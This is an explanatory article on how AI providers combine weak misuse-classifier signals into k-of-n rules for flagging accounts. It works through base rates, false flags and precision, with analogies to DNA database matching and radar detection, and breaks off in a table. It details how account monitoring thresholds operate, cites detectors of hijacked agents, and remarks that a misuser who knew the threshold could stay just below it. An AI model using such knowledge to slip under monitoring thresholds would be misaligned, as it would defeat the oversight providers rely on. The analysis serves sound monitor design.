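# Counting weak misuse signals: k-of-n alert rules in AI monitoring and when their false flags outnumber the true ones

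## How AI companies turn weak signals into flagged accounts

Companies that sell access to AI models forbid certain uses, such as planning violence or developing malware, and monitor their traffic for violations. Software does most of this monitoring by testing prompts and answers for signs of forbidden use. When an account accumulates enough signs, the company warns, restricts or bans it. Each sign is weak evidence, because the tests miss a lot of misuse and ordinary work sometimes triggers them. Several signs together are stronger evidence, but how much stronger depends on how rare misusers are and whether the tests tend to be wrong about the same people.

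### What a misuse classifier reads

The basic tool is the classifier, a program that judges a piece of activity. In April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, the abuse policy of Amazon's cloud service for AI models, defined a classifier as an algorithm that processes a model's inputs and outputs and "assigns type of harm and level of confidence". The operator sets the confidence threshold at which the classifier fires. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also more innocent activity. Below, "weak classifier" means an automated test for one kind of misuse that often misses it and sometimes fires on innocent activity.

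Some classifiers read one message at a time. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a fast first classifier that checks only whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a slower reasoning model determines whether the answer is dangerous enough to block. Other classifiers follow a whole session. Alfano, Stein and colleagues built one at Reflection AI that reads the model's activations (the numbers passing through the network) at every token, or roughly every word (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). The broadest monitoring covers an account's history, because a message can look harmless alone and still belong to a worrying pattern across several conversations, as OpenAI explains in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026).

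One signal can be enough to block one answer, since a user blocked by mistake has to do little more than try again. Acting on the account is more serious, and the content of a single message seldom shows whether the user is doing something wrong. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Anthropic's model Claude to click a button on a website. That user may be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers. Requests about software flaws are ambiguous in the same way, and OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* warns customers that its safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security research or defensive work.

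### Counting in the companies' own rules

So the companies count weak signals. Sumers and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, describe the usual method as running classifiers on single interactions and then combining the results "into metrics like violation rate" to find harmful users. They add a second method, in which a model summarises an account's activity for human reviewers. Anthropic tells business customers that its warnings depend on "ongoing thresholds of violative behavior" across their whole account, and it lists repeated violations among its grounds for a ban.

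Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, says it scores customers for possible abuse. Classifiers label harmful content by category and severity, and another program scores each customer on how often this content appears, how severe it is and whether the conduct looks intentional. Repeated attempts to jailbreak the model, or get around its safety training, raise the score. By default, another AI model then does a second review, and a person reviews harder cases. If the review confirms that the abuse has passed a threshold, Microsoft emails the customer and usually gives them a chance to explain or fix the problem before suspending access.

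OpenAI has published the most detail. For GPT-5, it sorts requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly reaches the high levels gets an error and a warning by email, and if the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, it loses access to the model. For its specialised cybersecurity models, OpenAI may withdraw access when suspicious activity "exceeds defined thresholds", and it may limit access while it reviews the activity. According to the GPT-5.6 card, accounts that reach set levels of biological or cyber risk may receive deeper automated review and sometimes human review, and OpenAI judges them using "a variety of signals". The consequences range from extra monitoring to a ban. OpenAI can also make GPT-6 Astra refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Google's policy for its Gemini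 models is vaguer, but *Abuse monitoring* provides for manual review of a project that "consistently exhibits suspicious activity".

These schemes differ in detail, but a simple model, the k-of-n rule, describes what they share. It flags an account when at least k of n tests fire. The n tests may be different classifiers, each looking for a different kind of misuse, or n messages checked by one classifier. A cut-off on the violation rate is a rule of the second kind. For example, a 5% cut-off over 200 messages requires 10 violations. Most of the published descriptions concern repeated firings of one classifier. Microsoft's score, which combines harmful content with jailbreak attempts, and OpenAI's variety of signals come closest to a count across different tests. A plain k-of-n rule weighs all signals equally, but neither company does.

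None of these companies publishes k, n or the error rates of its rule for flagging accounts. An obvious reason to keep k secret is that a misuser who knew it could stop one signal short. That reason explains less well why the error rates are unpublished. The GPT-5.6 card does report that OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult test set, but it gives no false-alarm figure. An outsider can learn very little from a catch rate alone, since a classifier that flagged everything would score 100%.

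### Two error rates and a base rate

A classifier's false-positive rate, p, is the share of innocent accounts it fires on. Its detection rate, q, which many papers call recall or sensitivity, is the share of misusing accounts it fires on. The base rate, b, is the share of all accounts that are misusing the system, and it does not depend on the classifier.

What a company (or a customer who has just lost access) most wants to know is a fourth number. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really are misusers, and it follows from the other three:

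precision = (b × q) / (b × q + (1 − b) × p)

The numerator is the share of all accounts that belong to misusers and are flagged. The denominator adds the share that are innocent and flagged. An innocent account is a false flag only if the whole rule flags it, so one that sets off two classifiers doesn't count if the rule requires three. When precision falls below one half, false flags outnumber true ones.

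An invented service has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to misusers, a base rate of 1 in 10,000. That rate fits rare, serious misuse better than rule-breaking in general, for which Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts in six months. The service runs 20 weak classifiers, each giving one verdict per account. Each classifier fires on 1% of innocent accounts and 30% of misusers. Suppose first that the company flags accounts based on a single classifier's verdict.

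| | Classifier fires | Classifier does not fire | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misusers | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Innocent accounts | 99,990 | 9,899,010 | 9,999,000 |
| All accounts | 100,290 | 9,899,710 | 10,000,000 |

Only 300 of the 100,290 flagged accounts belong to misusers, a precision of about 0.3%. Human reviewers can clear the innocent accounts, but at five minutes per account, reviewing all the flagged ones would take about 8,400 hours. Reviewers would spend about 28 hours reading other people's conversations for each misuser they found.

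A false-positive rate of 1% means that the classifier flags 1% of the innocent accounts, which is 99,990 accounts in the second row of the table. This rate is easily mistaken for the share of flagged accounts that are innocent. That share is 99.7%, because the flagged accounts in the first column include only 300 misusers. It would be 1% only if the classifier had flagged about 3 innocent accounts along with those 300.

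### An old problem in computer security

Designers of computer network alarms met this difficulty long before there were chatbots to monitor. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill. The base-rate fallacy is ignoring how rare the disease is and putting the chance near 99%. The invented AI service has the same base rate and false-positive rate as Axelsson's example, so even if its single classifier caught all 1,000 misusers, precision would still be just under 1%.

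Axelsson then worked through a small computer network that writes a million log records a day and suffers two break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. Even with a detector that never misses, the false-positive rate has to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of the alarms to be real. Cutting the detection rate to 70% lowers that share only to about 58%. Raising the false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000 does far more damage, because staff then face 100 false alarms a day against at most two true ones. Axelsson expected them to stop paying attention long before false alarms became that frequent. In the invented service, a single classifier with a 30% detection rate would produce as many true flags as false ones if it fired on about 1 innocent account in 33,000, but it now fires on 1 in 100.

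Recent classifiers detect much more than 30%, but the same arithmetic applies to them. The probe that Alfano and colleagues built caught 93.1% of harmful chunks of activity, against 72.7% for a language model reading the text, with both set to flag at most 5% of benign sessions. These rates are for pieces of sessions and may not carry over to accounts. If they did, the probe would flag 931 of the 1,000 misusers in the example along with almost 500,000 innocent accounts, a precision of about 0.19%. That is lower than the weak classifier's precision, because the probe's detection rate is about three times as high but its false-positive rate is five times as high. An operator could choose a stricter setting, but the probe would then miss more misuse.

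The same pattern appears in measured results from *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), which covers detectors meant to notice when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. Given one attacked run and one harmless run, one detector ranked the attacked run as more suspicious about 88% of the time, which is a good result on the usual score. But when attacks made up 2% of the runs, it gave 12.2 false alerts for each true one, and at 0.1% its estimated precision was 0.4%. Precision also depended on the kind of harmless activity. At the 2% rate, it was 11.7% when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when all of them were "hard negatives", harmless cases that are difficult to tell from attacks. A false-positive rate therefore depends partly on who the customers are. The 1% in the example is an average across customers, and a poet and a penetration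 tester are unlikely to face the same risk of a false flag.

As misuse gets rarer, a monitor needs a lower false-positive rate to keep the same precision. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives a worked example in which a defence screens 100,000 interactions, 1,000 of them attacks. It stops 900 attacks and wrongly interferes with 990 of the 99,000 harmless interactions, so its precision is 47.6%. If attacks become ten times rarer, precision drops to about 8%, and the defence has to cut its false-positive rate tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, to bring precision back to 47.4%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors of language models, accounts for this by using the formula above to calculate precision at a stated base rate, because the mix of cases in a test set may not resemble real traffic.

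### The case for waiting for more signals

It is hard to cut one classifier's false-positive rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 33,000 without losing most of its detections. Combining several poor classifiers looks much easier. Researchers in computer security had the same idea. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every alarm is costly when few users are hackers, while ignoring the alarms makes the system useless, and proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to them.

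In theory, requiring several classifiers to agree removes most false flags. Suppose the company picks two of its 20 classifiers in advance and flags an account only when both fire. If the second fires on 1% of innocent accounts whether or not the first has, both will fire on 1 in 10,000, which produces about 1,000 false flags instead of the 99,990 from one classifier. By the same reasoning, the pair catches 9% of misusers, or 90 of them. Requiring a third classifier to fire as well leaves about 10 innocent accounts and 27 misusers flagged. Precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to misusers, rises from 0.3% with one classifier to 73% with three.

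Requiring three particular classifiers to fire misses 973 of the 1,000 misusers, so a company would rather flag accounts that set off any three of the 20. But there are 1,140 ways to choose three classifiers from 20, and each gives an innocent account another chance to be flagged. The calculation also assumes that an innocent user who has set off one classifier is no more likely than anyone else to set off another. That is implausible for a penetration tester, whose legitimate work can set off several.

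## How coincidences are counted in a DNA database search

Forensic scientists met both of these difficulties in DNA databases. A search that accepts partial matches counts how many tests agree, as a k-of-n rule does, so an innocent person has many ways to match by chance. Relatives in the database are also more likely to have results that agree. Geneticists could calculate how many coincidences to expect, and in 2005 a court order in Arizona let them check the calculation against a real database. The calculation was roughly right for the weaker matches but far too low for the stronger ones.

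### From one locus to a whole profile

A DNA profile records how many times a short piece of genetic code repeats at each of several fixed places in the genome, called loci (singular: locus). The code repeats "like a single word typed over and over", as the US standards institute NIST (2016) puts it, and the number of repeats varies between people. Everyone has two copies of each locus, one from each parent, so each locus gives two numbers. Two profiles match at a locus if both numbers agree. American laboratories used 13 loci until the end of 2016 and have used 20 since.

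A match at one locus is weak evidence. In *The Rarity of DNA Profiles*, Weir (2007) used FBI data on white Americans to calculate how often two unrelated people match at each of the 13 loci. The chance ranges from about 1 in 5 at the least varied locus to about 1 in 36 at the most varied. Under the product rule, which multiplies these chances together, two people match at both of those loci about once in 180 comparisons and at all 13 about once in 500 trillion.

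Multiplying is valid only if the loci are independent, meaning that a match at one locus doesn't change the chance of a match at another. Forensic laboratories try to choose independent loci. *Developing criteria and data to determine best options* (Ge, Eisenberg and Budowle, 2012), a review of candidates for the larger American set, describes two that lie close together on the same chromosome. Across the population they behave almost independently, but within a family they tend to be inherited together, so an analyst comparing relatives cannot simply multiply their results.

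A court usually hears a different number, the random match probability, which is the chance that an unrelated innocent person has the DNA profile in question. The laboratory calculates it with the same product rule but uses the frequencies of the particular numbers in that profile, so a profile of common numbers has a higher random match probability than one with several rare numbers. Weir's 1 in 500 trillion is an average over all the profiles two people might share, which makes it better for predicting coincidences across a whole database, where nobody has picked out a profile in advance.

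### One against all and all against all

In an ordinary search, the police compare one crime-scene profile with the N people in a database. If all of them are innocent and unrelated to the source, the expected number of chance matches is N × p, where p is the random match probability, the equivalent of a classifier's false-positive rate. For a full 13-locus profile, Ge and colleagues assume a database of 100 million people and a match probability of 1 in 1,000 trillion, which gives one expected chance match per 10 million searches.

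Old or damaged samples are less reassuring. *DNA Matches and Statistics*, a post on a legal blog, describes a 2004 search of 338,000 Californian offenders for the source of badly deteriorated DNA from a 1972 murder. The sample gave results at fewer than half of the usual loci, and the prosecutor put the chance of a coincidental match at 1 in 1.1 million. N × p is then about 0.31, so roughly one search in four of this kind would hit at least one innocent person. The US national database guards against this with a rule of its own: as Ge and colleagues explain, it required at least 10 of the 13 loci from a crime-scene sample, to limit the number of chance hits. (The random match probability and the expected number of hits answer different questions, as two FBI scientists stress in Budowle and Baechtel (2006), *Random Match Probabilities and Database Search Estimates Provide Different Answers*,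 and neither is the probability that a particular match is innocent.)

Comparing every profile in a database with every other produces many more coincidences than comparing one profile with the rest, because N people form N(N − 1)/2 pairs and each pair could match by chance. The birthday problem is an example. In a room of 100 people, one guest can compare birthdays with 99 others, and with a 1 in 365 chance each time, the expected number of matches is 0.27. If all the guests compare birthdays with each other, they make 4,950 comparisons, and the expected number of matches is about 13.6. A group of 23 people forms 253 pairs, which is enough to make a shared birthday more likely than not.

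Doubling the size of a database roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Weir calculated that among about 28 million unrelated people, there is an even chance that at least two match at all 13 loci, although the chance for any given pair is 1 in 500 trillion. The American database is now close to that size. *National and state-level datasets of United States forensic DNA databases 2001–2025* (Pryor, Ranka and colleagues, 2025) lists about 17 million offenders and 5 million arrestees for February 2024. Those 22 million profiles form about 240 trillion pairs. If everyone were unrelated, the expected number of chance matches at all 13 loci would be about 0.5. The database's growth was one reason for the move to 20 loci, which NIST compares to a growing city adding an area code.

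### The Arizona count

In 2001 Kathryn Troyer, an analyst at Arizona's state crime laboratory, noticed that two men in the state's offender database matched at nine of the 13 loci. One was black and the other white, so they were unlikely to be brothers. The laboratory estimated the random match probability for the shared nine-locus profile at 1 in 754 million, yet the database held only about 65,000 people. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI resists scrutiny of ‘matches’*, Bicka Barlow, a San Francisco public defender whose client faced a murder charge after a nine-locus match, came across Troyer's finding and obtained a court order for a count of all such pairs. The laboratory reported 122 pairs that matched at exactly nine loci, 20 at ten, one at eleven and one at twelve.

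Brenner (2007), in *Arizona DNA Database Matches*, worked out how many to expect if everyone in the database were unrelated and every locus independent. To keep the arithmetic short, he gave all 13 loci the same match chance, 1 in 13.66. The nine-locus figure takes four steps:

1. The database held 65,493 profiles, which form 65,493 × 65,492 / 2 = 2,144,633,778 pairs.
2. A given pair matches at nine named loci and differs at the other four with probability (1/13.66)⁹ × (12.66/13.66)⁴, or about 1 in 22 billion.
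3. The nine loci can be any nine of the 13, and there are 715 ways to choose them.
4. Multiplying the pairs by the 715 ways gives about 1.53 trillion opportunities for a nine-locus match. At 1 in 22 billion each, 68 of them should succeed.

The same steps give the other rows.

| Matching loci | Ways to choose them | Expected pairs | Observed pairs | Observed ÷ expected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
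| 9 | 715 | 68 | 122 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 286 | 2.2 | 20 | 9 |
| 11 | 78 | 0.05 | 1 | 22 |
| 12 | 13 | 0.0006 | 1 | 1,600 |

### What the critics left out

Barlow told the Arizona judge that the official statistics could be "wrong by orders of magnitude". The mathematician Keith Devlin (2006) also doubted such figures in *2006 Posts*, a collection of his monthly columns. He thought a match probability of 1 in 15 quadrillion absurd, since no laboratory measures anything that accurately, and he doubted that anyone knew enough about the independence of the loci to multiply 13 numbers together. In Arizona's database of "a mere 65,493 entries", about 1 profile in 228 matched another at nine or more loci, which he said appeared to contradict the product rule dramatically.

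Brenner replied that Devlin had confused people with pairs. Each profile in the database could match any of 65,492 others, at any nine of the 13 loci. The 1 in 228 figure covers all those possible matches. For two profiles picked at random, the observed rate of matching at nine or more loci was 144 in 2.14 billion, or about 1 in 15 million. Devlin made the same mistake when he guessed that the FBI's database, then about 3 million profiles, would contain several pairs matching at all 13 loci. Three million people form about 4.5 trillion pairs, so the expected number of such matches among unrelated people, by the product rule, is about 0.008.

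Brenner also calculated how large the product rule's error would be if it caused the whole nine-locus excess. The observed count was too high by a factor of 1.8. The 22 billion in the second step is roughly the product of 40 such factors, so the product rule would have been wrong by one factor in 40.

Even this overstates the problem, because part of the gap comes from Brenner's shortcut of giving every locus the same average chance of matching. In reality, pairs match more easily at loci that vary less. Using Weir's 13 separate chances in the same calculation raises the expected number of nine-locus matches from 68 to about 106. Mueller (2008), in *Can simple population genetic models reconcile partial match frequencies*, simulated databases of 65,493 unrelated people with the ethnic mix of Arizona's prisons, compared every pair, and found about 100 nine-locus matches on average. Steven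 Myers, a Californian state analyst, also told colleagues that about 100 of the 144 Arizona matches were to be expected. An operator who treats 20 unequal classifiers as 20 average ones should expect a similar error, since the classifiers that fire most readily contribute more than their share of the high counts.

Devlin's call for a test against real data was better justified. The reference samples behind the official statistics covered a few hundred people per ethnic group, and Mueller points out that in a sample of 100 or 200 people almost no pairs match at more than five or six loci. Samples that small could support the multiplication for a few loci, but only a database as big as Arizona's could check it at nine or ten. The head of the FBI's database unit nevertheless called Troyer's findings "misleading" and "meaningless", and the bureau fought similar searches in other states, according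 to the Los Angeles Times. The legal scholar Kaye, reviewing the dispute in *Trawling DNA Databases for Partial Matches* (2009), thought the claims of dramatic departures exaggerated but the arguments against further research unpersuasive. That seems right, because the search revealed matches at more loci than the reference samples were large enough to show.

### Relatives and the growing excess

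In the last column of the table, the excess jumps from 1.8 to 9 to 22 to 1,600, whereas it might grow gently from row to row if the product rule were only a little off. The last two figures rest on one pair each, so their exact size means little. The ten-locus figure is harder to dismiss. Mueller's simulations of unrelated people produced an average of 3.9 ten-locus matches, while Arizona found 20. He put the probability of the Arizona result under that model at less than 1 in 5 million.

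The likely cause is that some of the people were related. At any one locus, full siblings have a 1 in 4 chance of inheriting the same two copies from their parents, and they can also match by luck. In Weir's figures, siblings have a 34% to 50% chance of matching at each locus and about a 5 in a million chance of matching at all 13. For unrelated people, the same calculation gives about a 2 in 100 trillion chance of matching at all 13, so siblings are about 250 million times as likely to match.

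Siblings are more likely than unrelated people to match at each locus, and this difference compounds with every locus, so a few sibling pairs can account for most of the strongest matches. The next table compares Brenner's expected number of matches among all 2.14 billion pairs with the number that 1,000 sibling pairs would add, calculated from Weir's per-locus probabilities.

| Matching loci | 2.14 billion unrelated pairs | 1,000 sibling pairs | Siblings' share of the total |
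| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | 68 | 22 | 24% |
| 10 | 2.2 | 5.8 | 73% |
| 11 | 0.05 | 1.0 | 95% |
| 12 | 0.0006 | 0.1 | over 99% |

Fewer than one pair in two million here is a sibling pair, but an analyst who ignored siblings would be off by about a third at nine loci and would underestimate the number of coincidences more than a hundredfold at twelve. Requiring more matching loci still reduces the number of coincidences, but much more slowly than the product rule implies, because siblings make up a growing share of the pairs that still match.

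The evidence that this happened in Arizona is good but incomplete. Kozicki and Walsh (2014), two Chicago public defenders who favour opening the databases, report in *You Call That a Coincidence* that the eleven-locus and twelve-locus pairs turned out to be siblings. The evidence for the 20 ten-locus pairs is indirect. Mueller added sibling pairs to his simulated databases and found that siblings alone did not fit, because enough siblings to explain the ten-locus matches produced too many nine-locus matches. When he also allowed for shared ancestry within ethnic groups, between 1,000 and 3,000 sibling pairs gave a plausible fit, but even his best models gave the Arizona result a probability of only 9% to 12%. He suggested checking a few hundred people from the database. If the explanation is right, between 3% and 9% of them should have a sibling in it.

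Other relatives matter much less. Mueller included 19,000 parent-and-child pairs in one simulated database, making up more than half the people in it, and still found far fewer than 20 ten-locus matches. A parent and child always share one of the two copies at a locus, but a match requires both.

Tvedebrink, Eriksen and colleagues (2012) had cleaner data from Denmark in *Analysis of matches and partial-matches in a Danish STR data set*. They began with 53,295 profiles and removed 1,283 repeat tests of the same people, one twin from each of 48 identical pairs, and a few hundred incomplete or unexplained profiles. They then compared the remaining 51,517 with each other, about 1.3 billion pairs. The profiles still resembled each other more than those of unrelated people should, and close relatives accounted for most of the excess. Their preferred estimate was 2.6 full-sibling pairs per million,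 or about 3,400 pairs in total. This is roughly ten times the rate they would expect if every Danish adult had exactly one sibling. They suggest that social factors and the way people come to be in the database may explain the difference. A police database is not a random sample of the country, and if brothers tend to get into trouble together, both end up in it.

Duplicates can cause an even larger excess. A court-ordered search in Maryland found three pairs of profiles that matched at all 13 loci in a database of fewer than 30,000 people. Experts told the Los Angeles Times that these were most likely the same person entered twice, identical twins or brothers, but Maryland officials never checked.

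### Accounts in place of profiles

The parts of a DNA search correspond to the parts of an account-monitoring system as follows.

| DNA database | Account monitoring |
| --- | --- |
| A person's profile | An account |
| A locus | A classifier |
| A match at one locus | One classifier firing |
| A partial match at k loci | k classifiers firing |
| Chance of a match at one locus, about 7% | False-positive rate, 1% in the invented service |
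| Relatives in the database | Innocent users whose work sets off several classifiers |

The 715 ways of choosing nine loci correspond to the 1,140 ways of choosing three classifiers from 20. The relatives matter more, because they show how an assumption can pass a test on low counts and fail on high ones. A small group of penetration testers or crime novelists who regularly set off several classifiers may barely affect the number of accounts with one or two firings. But the group could supply nearly all the innocent accounts with five or six, which are the ones a company is most likely to ban. The DNA results do not show how large such a group is, but they suggest that it could be a very small share of customers and still make the product rule useless for accounts with that many firings.

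The mapping breaks down in three places, and the first works in the monitor's favour. A monitor tests each account once against a fixed set of classifiers and does not compare accounts with each other. The invented service therefore has 9,999,000 innocent accounts to worry about, not the 50 trillion pairs that 10 million accounts would form, and the birthday problem does not arise. If the classifiers were independent, the expected number of innocent accounts with exactly k firings would be

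9,999,000 × (ways to choose k of 20) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁰⁻ᵏ

This is Brenner's calculation with accounts in place of pairs. Adding the results for k and every higher count gives the number of false flags from a k-of-n rule.

The second difference puts the monitor at a disadvantage. Apart from laboratory errors and damaged samples, the person who left the DNA matches at every locus, so a clear mismatch at even one locus rules a suspect out. The two men Troyer noticed differed at four loci, so a complete crime-scene profile from one would have cleared the other. A classifier's failure to fire doesn't clear a user, because each classifier in the invented service misses 70% of misusers, and the average misuser sets off only six of the 20. Each classifier is less likely to fire by chance than an average locus is to match by chance. But a DNA laboratory can require a match at every locus it can read,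 while a company that required all 20 classifiers to fire would catch no one.

The third difference is how long the measured rates stay accurate. Geneticists can measure how common each result is at a locus and use the figure for years, because the loci rarely mutate. The working group that chose the new American set preferred mutation rates below 0.3% per generation. The FBI official who manages the database told NIST that the laboratories deliberately chose markers that reveal nothing about how a person "looks or behaves", whereas the input to a misuse classifier is almost entirely behaviour. A classifier's false-positive rate changes when the company retrains it or moves its threshold, or when customers find new uses for the model.

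## How many independent classifiers a k-of-n rule can carry

Suppose the invented service has 1,000 misusers among 10 million accounts, and its classifiers err independently, each firing on 1% of innocent accounts and 30% of misusers. With 20 classifiers, the company has to require at least four firings for most of the flagged accounts to belong to misusers. If it requires three firings, it can use at most seven classifiers. If it requires only one or two, most of the flagged accounts will be innocent however many classifiers it uses.

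All the figures for the service assume conditional independence, which means that among innocent accounts, one classifier firing doesn't change the probability that another will, and the same is true among misusers. Firings are still correlated across all accounts combined, because misusers set off more classifiers than innocent users do. Real classifiers violate this assumption, mostly in ways that add innocent accounts with many firings, so the limits are closer to a best case than to a forecast.

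### The binomial tail

The formula given earlier for 20 classifiers works for any number. The chance that exactly j of n fire on an innocent account is

C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the n classifiers fire, and the other two factors are the probabilities that those j all fire and that the rest do not fire. The probability that exactly three of 20 classifiers fire is 1,140 × 0.000001 × 0.843, or about 0.00096.

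Adding the terms for every j from 3 to 20 gives the binomial tail, the chance that a 3-of-20 rule flags an innocent account. It is about 0.0010036, which means 10,035 false flags. Replacing p with the detection rate, q, gives a 96.5% chance that the rule flags a misuser.

C(n, k) × pᵏ is usually good enough for a quick estimate of false flags. In the example it gives a probability of 0.00114, or about 11,400 false flags, which is 14% too many because it counts every group of three firing classifiers, so an account with four firings is counted four times. The formula works well when the average innocent account sets off far fewer than one classifier (here, 0.2). It fails for misusers, who set off six on average, because it gives them an impossible probability of 30.8.

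With hundreds of classifiers or messages, the number of combinations can become too large for ordinary software to handle. *An Efficient Method for Evaluating the Feasibility of Spaceborne SAR* (Kononov, 2025) avoids this by computing the same tail probability with a standard function, the regularised incomplete beta function, evaluated at p with parameters k and n − k + 1.

### Twenty classifiers

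The full calculation for the invented service gives these results.

| Firings required (k) | False flags | Misusers caught | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,820,749 | 999 | 0.05% |
| 2 | 168,577 | 992 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 10,035 | 965 | 8.8% |
| 4 | 426 | 893 | 68% |
| 5 | 14 | 762 | 98% |
| 6 | 0.3 | 584 | 99.9% |

Raising k from three to four spares about 9,600 innocent accounts but misses 72 more misusers. Raising it to five spares another 412 innocent accounts and misses another 130 misusers. Going to six is hard to justify on these numbers, since it misses 179 more misusers to spare only 13 innocent accounts.

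Whether 8.8% precision is too low depends on what a flag leads to. If each flag sends the account to a human reviewer who needs five minutes, reviewers spend about 57 minutes for each misuser found under a 3-of-20 rule, compared with 28 hours under a single classifier. Many companies would accept that. Under the 4-of-20 rule, they spend about seven minutes. If a flag leads to an automatic ban, the company bans about ten innocent customers for every misuser under the 3-of-20 rule, and about one for every two misusers under the 4-of-20 rule.

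Under these assumptions, no other way of combining the 20 verdicts would do better than counting them. The best rule for independent yes-or-no decisions with known error rates is the Chair–Varshney rule, according to *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (2026). It weights each decision based on its error rates. When all the classifiers have the same error rates, the weights are equal and the rule becomes a count with a threshold.

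### Choosing k without the base rate

Radar engineers have counted weak signals this way since at least the 1950s. A radar sends several pulses towards the same spot, and noise can make any one echo look like a target. Schwartz (1956), in *A coincidence procedure for signal detection*, analysed a detector that requires a set number of successive pulses to exceed a threshold. The best version needed about 1.4 decibels (roughly 38%) more power than the optimal method, which adds up the echoes' strengths and so keeps information that is lost in counting.

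Trunk, in *Noncoherent Detection*, a survey for the US Naval Research Laboratory, calls this an M-out-of-N detector. Engineers use it because it is easy to build and ignores spikes of interference, although with many pulses Trunk generally prefers to add them up in batches and then count the batches. Trunk gives the example of a seven-of-ten rule in which each pulse has a 10% chance of a false alarm. By the binomial tail, the rule's false-alarm rate is about 1 in 110,000, so a test with a 10% false-alarm rate can still be useful if there are enough independent repeats. Trunk warns against using the detector when the noise is correlated from pulse to pulse, as it can be with echoes from rain or the sea.

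Methods for choosing k in these fields often leave out the base rate, which makes them dangerous to borrow. *Optimal number of users in Co-operative spectrum sensing in WRAN* (2014) deals with radios that vote on whether a licensed transmitter is using a channel. It chooses the k that minimises the false-alarm rate plus the miss rate. In the notation used here, its answer is

k = n / (1 + α), rounded up, where α = ln(p/q) / ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

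For the 20 classifiers, α is about 9.8 and the formula gives k = 2. A 2-of-20 rule has the lowest sum of the two error rates, about 2.5%, but it produces 168,577 false flags. This is because the formula gives the same weight to a percentage point of innocent accounts (99,990 people) as to a percentage point of misusers (ten people). That weighting is reasonable for a radio channel that is often busy and often free, but not when only 1 account in 10,000 is a misuser.

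Kononov's method, designed for finding ships in satellite radar images, sets k to the smallest value, starting from two, at which the whole rule has a lower false-alarm rate than a single pixel. For the service, that gives k = 3, because a 2-of-20 rule flags 1.7% of innocent accounts, more than one classifier's 1%. A 3-of-20 rule flags 0.1%, which is still 10,035 false flags.

The method suits Kononov's problem because he accounts for the rarity of ships before he starts counting. In his example, the radar searches a billion pixels and the chance of any false alarm can be at most 1 in 100,000, so he sets each pixel's false-alarm rate at 1 in 100 trillion. An AI company has no classifier that could meet a comparable standard, so it has to set k high enough to make up for the rarity of misuse.

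### The smallest k that can work

A k-of-n rule is at its most precise when n equals k, so that every classifier has to fire. The rule then flags a share b × qᵏ of all accounts correctly and a share (1 − b) × pᵏ wrongly, where b is the base rate. True flags outnumber false ones only if

(q/p)ᵏ > (1 − b)/b

The right-hand side is the odds against misuse, which are 9,999 to 1 in the service. The left-hand side grows by a factor of q/p, here 30, for each additional firing the rule requires. Two firings give 900, which is too low, and three give 27,000. So three is the smallest k that can work, regardless of how many classifiers the company has.

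Adding classifiers without raising k always lowers precision. Suppose the company flags any account with three firings and then adds another classifier. The only newly flagged accounts are those that had exactly two firings before and set off the new classifier. These accounts had more classifiers that did not fire than the accounts flagged earlier, which is more typical of innocent users. Each classifier misses 70% of misusers and correctly passes 99% of innocent accounts, so the ratio of misusers to innocent accounts in each new batch is about 71% (0.7/0.99) of the ratio in the batch before.

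In the service, the first three classifiers flag 27 misusers and 10 innocent accounts. The fourth adds 57 misusers and 30 innocent accounts, the fifth adds 79 and 59, and the sixth adds 93 and 97. The sixth is the first to add more innocent accounts than misusers, although most flagged accounts still belong to misusers until the company installs an eighth. The 20th adds 11 misusers and 1,441 innocent accounts. A team that looked only at overall precision would add more classifiers than the newly flagged accounts justify.

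### The limit for each k

The next table gives the largest number of classifiers at which true flags still outnumber false ones. The second column is for the service as described. The third is for the same service with 100 misusers among the 10 million accounts instead of 1,000. The last is for 1,000 misusers, but with a false-positive rate of 2% per classifier instead of 1%.

| Firings required (k) | Service as described | Misuse ten times rarer | False-positive rate of 2% |
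| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | none | none | none |
| 2 | none | none | none |
| 3 | 7 | none | none |
| 4 | 24 | 12 | 10 |
| 5 | 46 | 28 | 23 |
| 6 | 73 | 49 | 37 |

When k is 4 or more, doubling the classifiers' false-positive rate, p, raises the ratio of false flags to true ones more than making misuse ten times rarer does. False flags grow roughly with pᵏ, so doubling p produces about 16 times as many at k = 4 and 64 times as many at k = 6. Making misuse ten times rarer cuts the number of true flags by a factor of ten, whatever k is. If the company can improve its classifiers enough to halve p, false flags fall to about a sixteenth of their previous number at k = 4.

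A k-of-n rule can use any number of independent classifiers if k can rise with n. A 7-of-40 rule would catch 976 misusers and produce one or two false flags, compared with 762 misusers and 14 false flags for the 5-of-20 rule. The extra 20 classifiers therefore help only if the company raises k when it installs them.

### How an "any 3" rule decays

A company may well leave the threshold at three, because that number is easy to explain and write into a policy, and because new classifiers tend to arrive one at a time as the company discovers new kinds of misuse. Keeping the rule at any three firings would affect the service as follows.

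| Classifiers (n) | Misusers caught | False flags | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 27 | 10 | 73% |
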